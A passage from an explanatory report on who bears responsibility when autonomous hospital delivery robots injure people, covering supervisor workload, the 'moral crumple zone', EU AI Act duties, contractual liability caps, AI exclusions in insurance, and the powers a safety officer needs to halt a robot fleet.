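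The disabled zone is the clearest case. If the zone had held the robot to 0.5 m/s, the robot would have stopped 0.22 m from the visitor. But the log entry shows only which account was used to disable the zone. Someone else may have used a terminal the nurse had left open, or a manager may have told her to disable the zone because deliveries were late. The hospital should therefore answer as an organisation before anyone disciplines the nurse.

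In the last case, the alert went unanswered for 47 minutes. The supervision firm should also produce the list of other alerts its supervisor was handling, since she may have been busy with a robot blocking an ambulance entrance. These records are on the firm's server, so the hospital needs a contractual right to copies. The manufacturer also has a problem, because a robot whose protective scanner has stopped working properly shouldn't wait for a person to notice.

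### Why blame settles on the nearest person

The person named in a log entry is often the nurse or supervisor who was watching the robots, not the manager who decided how many she would watch. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator who had little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the firms behind it.

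Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light indicated that a valve had received the command to close, but it had stuck open. Operators misunderstood the situation and received much of the early blame. She also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but they had to take over suddenly from automation that had left them little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

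In her work on human oversight under the AI Act, the legal scholar Melanie Fink uses the term "liability sponge" for a person assigned to oversee a system who may be held responsible for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. A firm could benefit from adding a supervisor who makes the robot no safer, because it would have someone to blame.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often this happens. An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, published in 2020, gives her idea some support. When a human driver and an automated car sharing control both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. Companies are sometimes blamed too, as Cruise and Tesla were, but the operator in Tempe was the only party convicted of a crime.

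The usual argument for naming one responsible person is that they will pay more attention than a group in which everyone expects somebody else to act. This is a good argument, because a supervisor who knows that she must explain an unopened alert has a reason to open it. But the threat of blame can't make her notice a collision that takes a third of a second, or stay alert through hours in which nothing happens.

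Naming her is therefore fair only if she has the authority, time, information and training to prevent the harm. She must be able to stop any robot she watches without asking a manager, and her firm mustn't penalise her for a needless stop. Her workload must leave her time to respond. In the earlier queueing example with 11 robots, the average wait was 4.3 minutes even though she never took a break, so a firm that chose that workload can't fairly blame her for a four-minute delay. She also needs current images and fault reports, and regular practice in taking over the robot.

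Article 26 mentions training and authority but not time, which at best falls under "necessary support". Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. Making a supervisor aware of the bias is useful, but it doesn't reduce her workload. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

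### Contracts that shift the loss

Firms can agree among themselves who finally pays, but they can't use that agreement to reduce what they owe the visitor. Suppose her loss is €100,000, a defect in the supplied model caused the collision, and the manufacturer pays her in full. The manufacturer could then seek the full €100,000 from the model supplier, unless their contract says otherwise. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at €10,000, the manufacturer bears the other €90,000. If the manufacturer instead goes bankrupt before paying the visitor, she can claim €100,000 from the supplier, because the cap doesn't bind her.

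The new Product Liability Directive expressly allows a manufacturer to give up its claim against a small or very small software company. This may help start-ups sell models to large robot makers, but it also gives the start-ups less financial reason to find defects. An agreement that makes the hospital reimburse the manufacturer for every claim has a similar problem, because the hospital can't repair the model. The firm that controls the cause of a loss should normally bear it.

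For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement in which the model supplier promises to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. According to Eduverse, the AI Office may also recommend voluntary contract terms. The requirement for a written agreement no longer applies directly to robots that are high-risk only as machinery, and the European Union's list for the delegated acts omits it. A robot maker therefore has to negotiate for test results, notice of updates and access to old model versions.

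The hospital's contract with the supervision firm should set a maximum number of robots per supervisor and a response time for urgent alerts. A promise of "24-hour monitoring" would be almost useless in a dispute, since it specifies neither.

### What insurers require and exclude

EU law requires motor insurance for vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kg, which generally excludes slow robots. The hospital robot weighs 90 kg but drives at 3.6 km/h, so the hospital would normally rely on its general liability policy.

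Even if no law makes standards binding, they can affect insurance premiums and decisions on coverage, and each firm may have to show that it acted reasonably within its role (Autonomy Global, 2026). The article gives no policy terms, but an insurer could reasonably ask for the risk assessment, inspection records and proof that staff followed the manufacturer's instructions. A hospital that switches off a slow-down zone without recording why may therefore also put its insurance cover at risk.

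Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to bodily injury and property damage. Its definition of generative AI includes models that learn from data and can create content or responses, such as text, images and code. A robot's movement might count as a response, so before the robot starts work, the hospital should ask its insurer to state in writing whether the robot is covered.

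The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion, but designed it for policies that cover matters such as directors' decisions and professional errors, which seldom cover bodily injury anyway. This creates a possible gap in the supervision firm's cover. Its professional policy may exclude bodily injury, while its general policy may exclude AI or professional services. If a supervisor misses an alert and the robot injures someone, the insurer of each policy could argue that the other policy should pay.

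In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London also began offering specialist cover, through the start-up Armilla, for losses when AI performs worse than expected. This is useful for a company whose chatbot gives costly wrong answers, but a hospital needs to confirm that any such policy covers physical injury.

### Safety roles inside a firm

A contract can name the responsible firm, but that firm still needs a person to carry out the responsibility. The manufacturer, the hospital and the supervision firm should each name a safety officer who reports to top management, not to the head of sales or deliveries. Uber had no safety division before the Tempe crash, so responsibility for the risks of its test programme was poorly defined.

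The officer needs the power to halt the whole fleet. If 40 robots each pass 200 people during a 16-hour day, the fleet passes 500 people an hour. If staff then take 15 minutes to find a manager who can approve a halt, another 125 people pass a possibly faulty robot. The supervisor on duty should therefore be able to order a temporary halt and call the officer afterwards. The order must bring each robot to a safe state, because robots that stop wherever they are could block doors and lifts.

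The officer should also approve updates. Trying a new model on two robots for a week would produce 2,800 passages. Even if none involved contact, the trial would rule out only contact rates above about one in 900 passages, at 95% confidence. The officer should therefore require staged tests with a dummy near doors and replays of past near misses, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

Staff should rehearse a fleet halt at least once on a night shift and once with the radio link switched off, and time how long the last robot takes to stop. Before the fleet restarts, the officer should confirm that someone has copied the log, removed or repaired the suspected cause, and tested one robot. A delivery manager who is behind schedule shouldn't have the power to lift the halt.

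These powers do little good if the officer can lose her job for using them. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, raised this issue in a suit he filed in a federal court in California in 2025. He alleges that he warned the company's chief executive and chief engineer about the force of its humanoids, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about 6 mm deep into a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors who then provided funding.

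Gruendel says Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after his most direct written complaints, and gave a change in business direction as the reason. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false. No court appears to have ruled on them.
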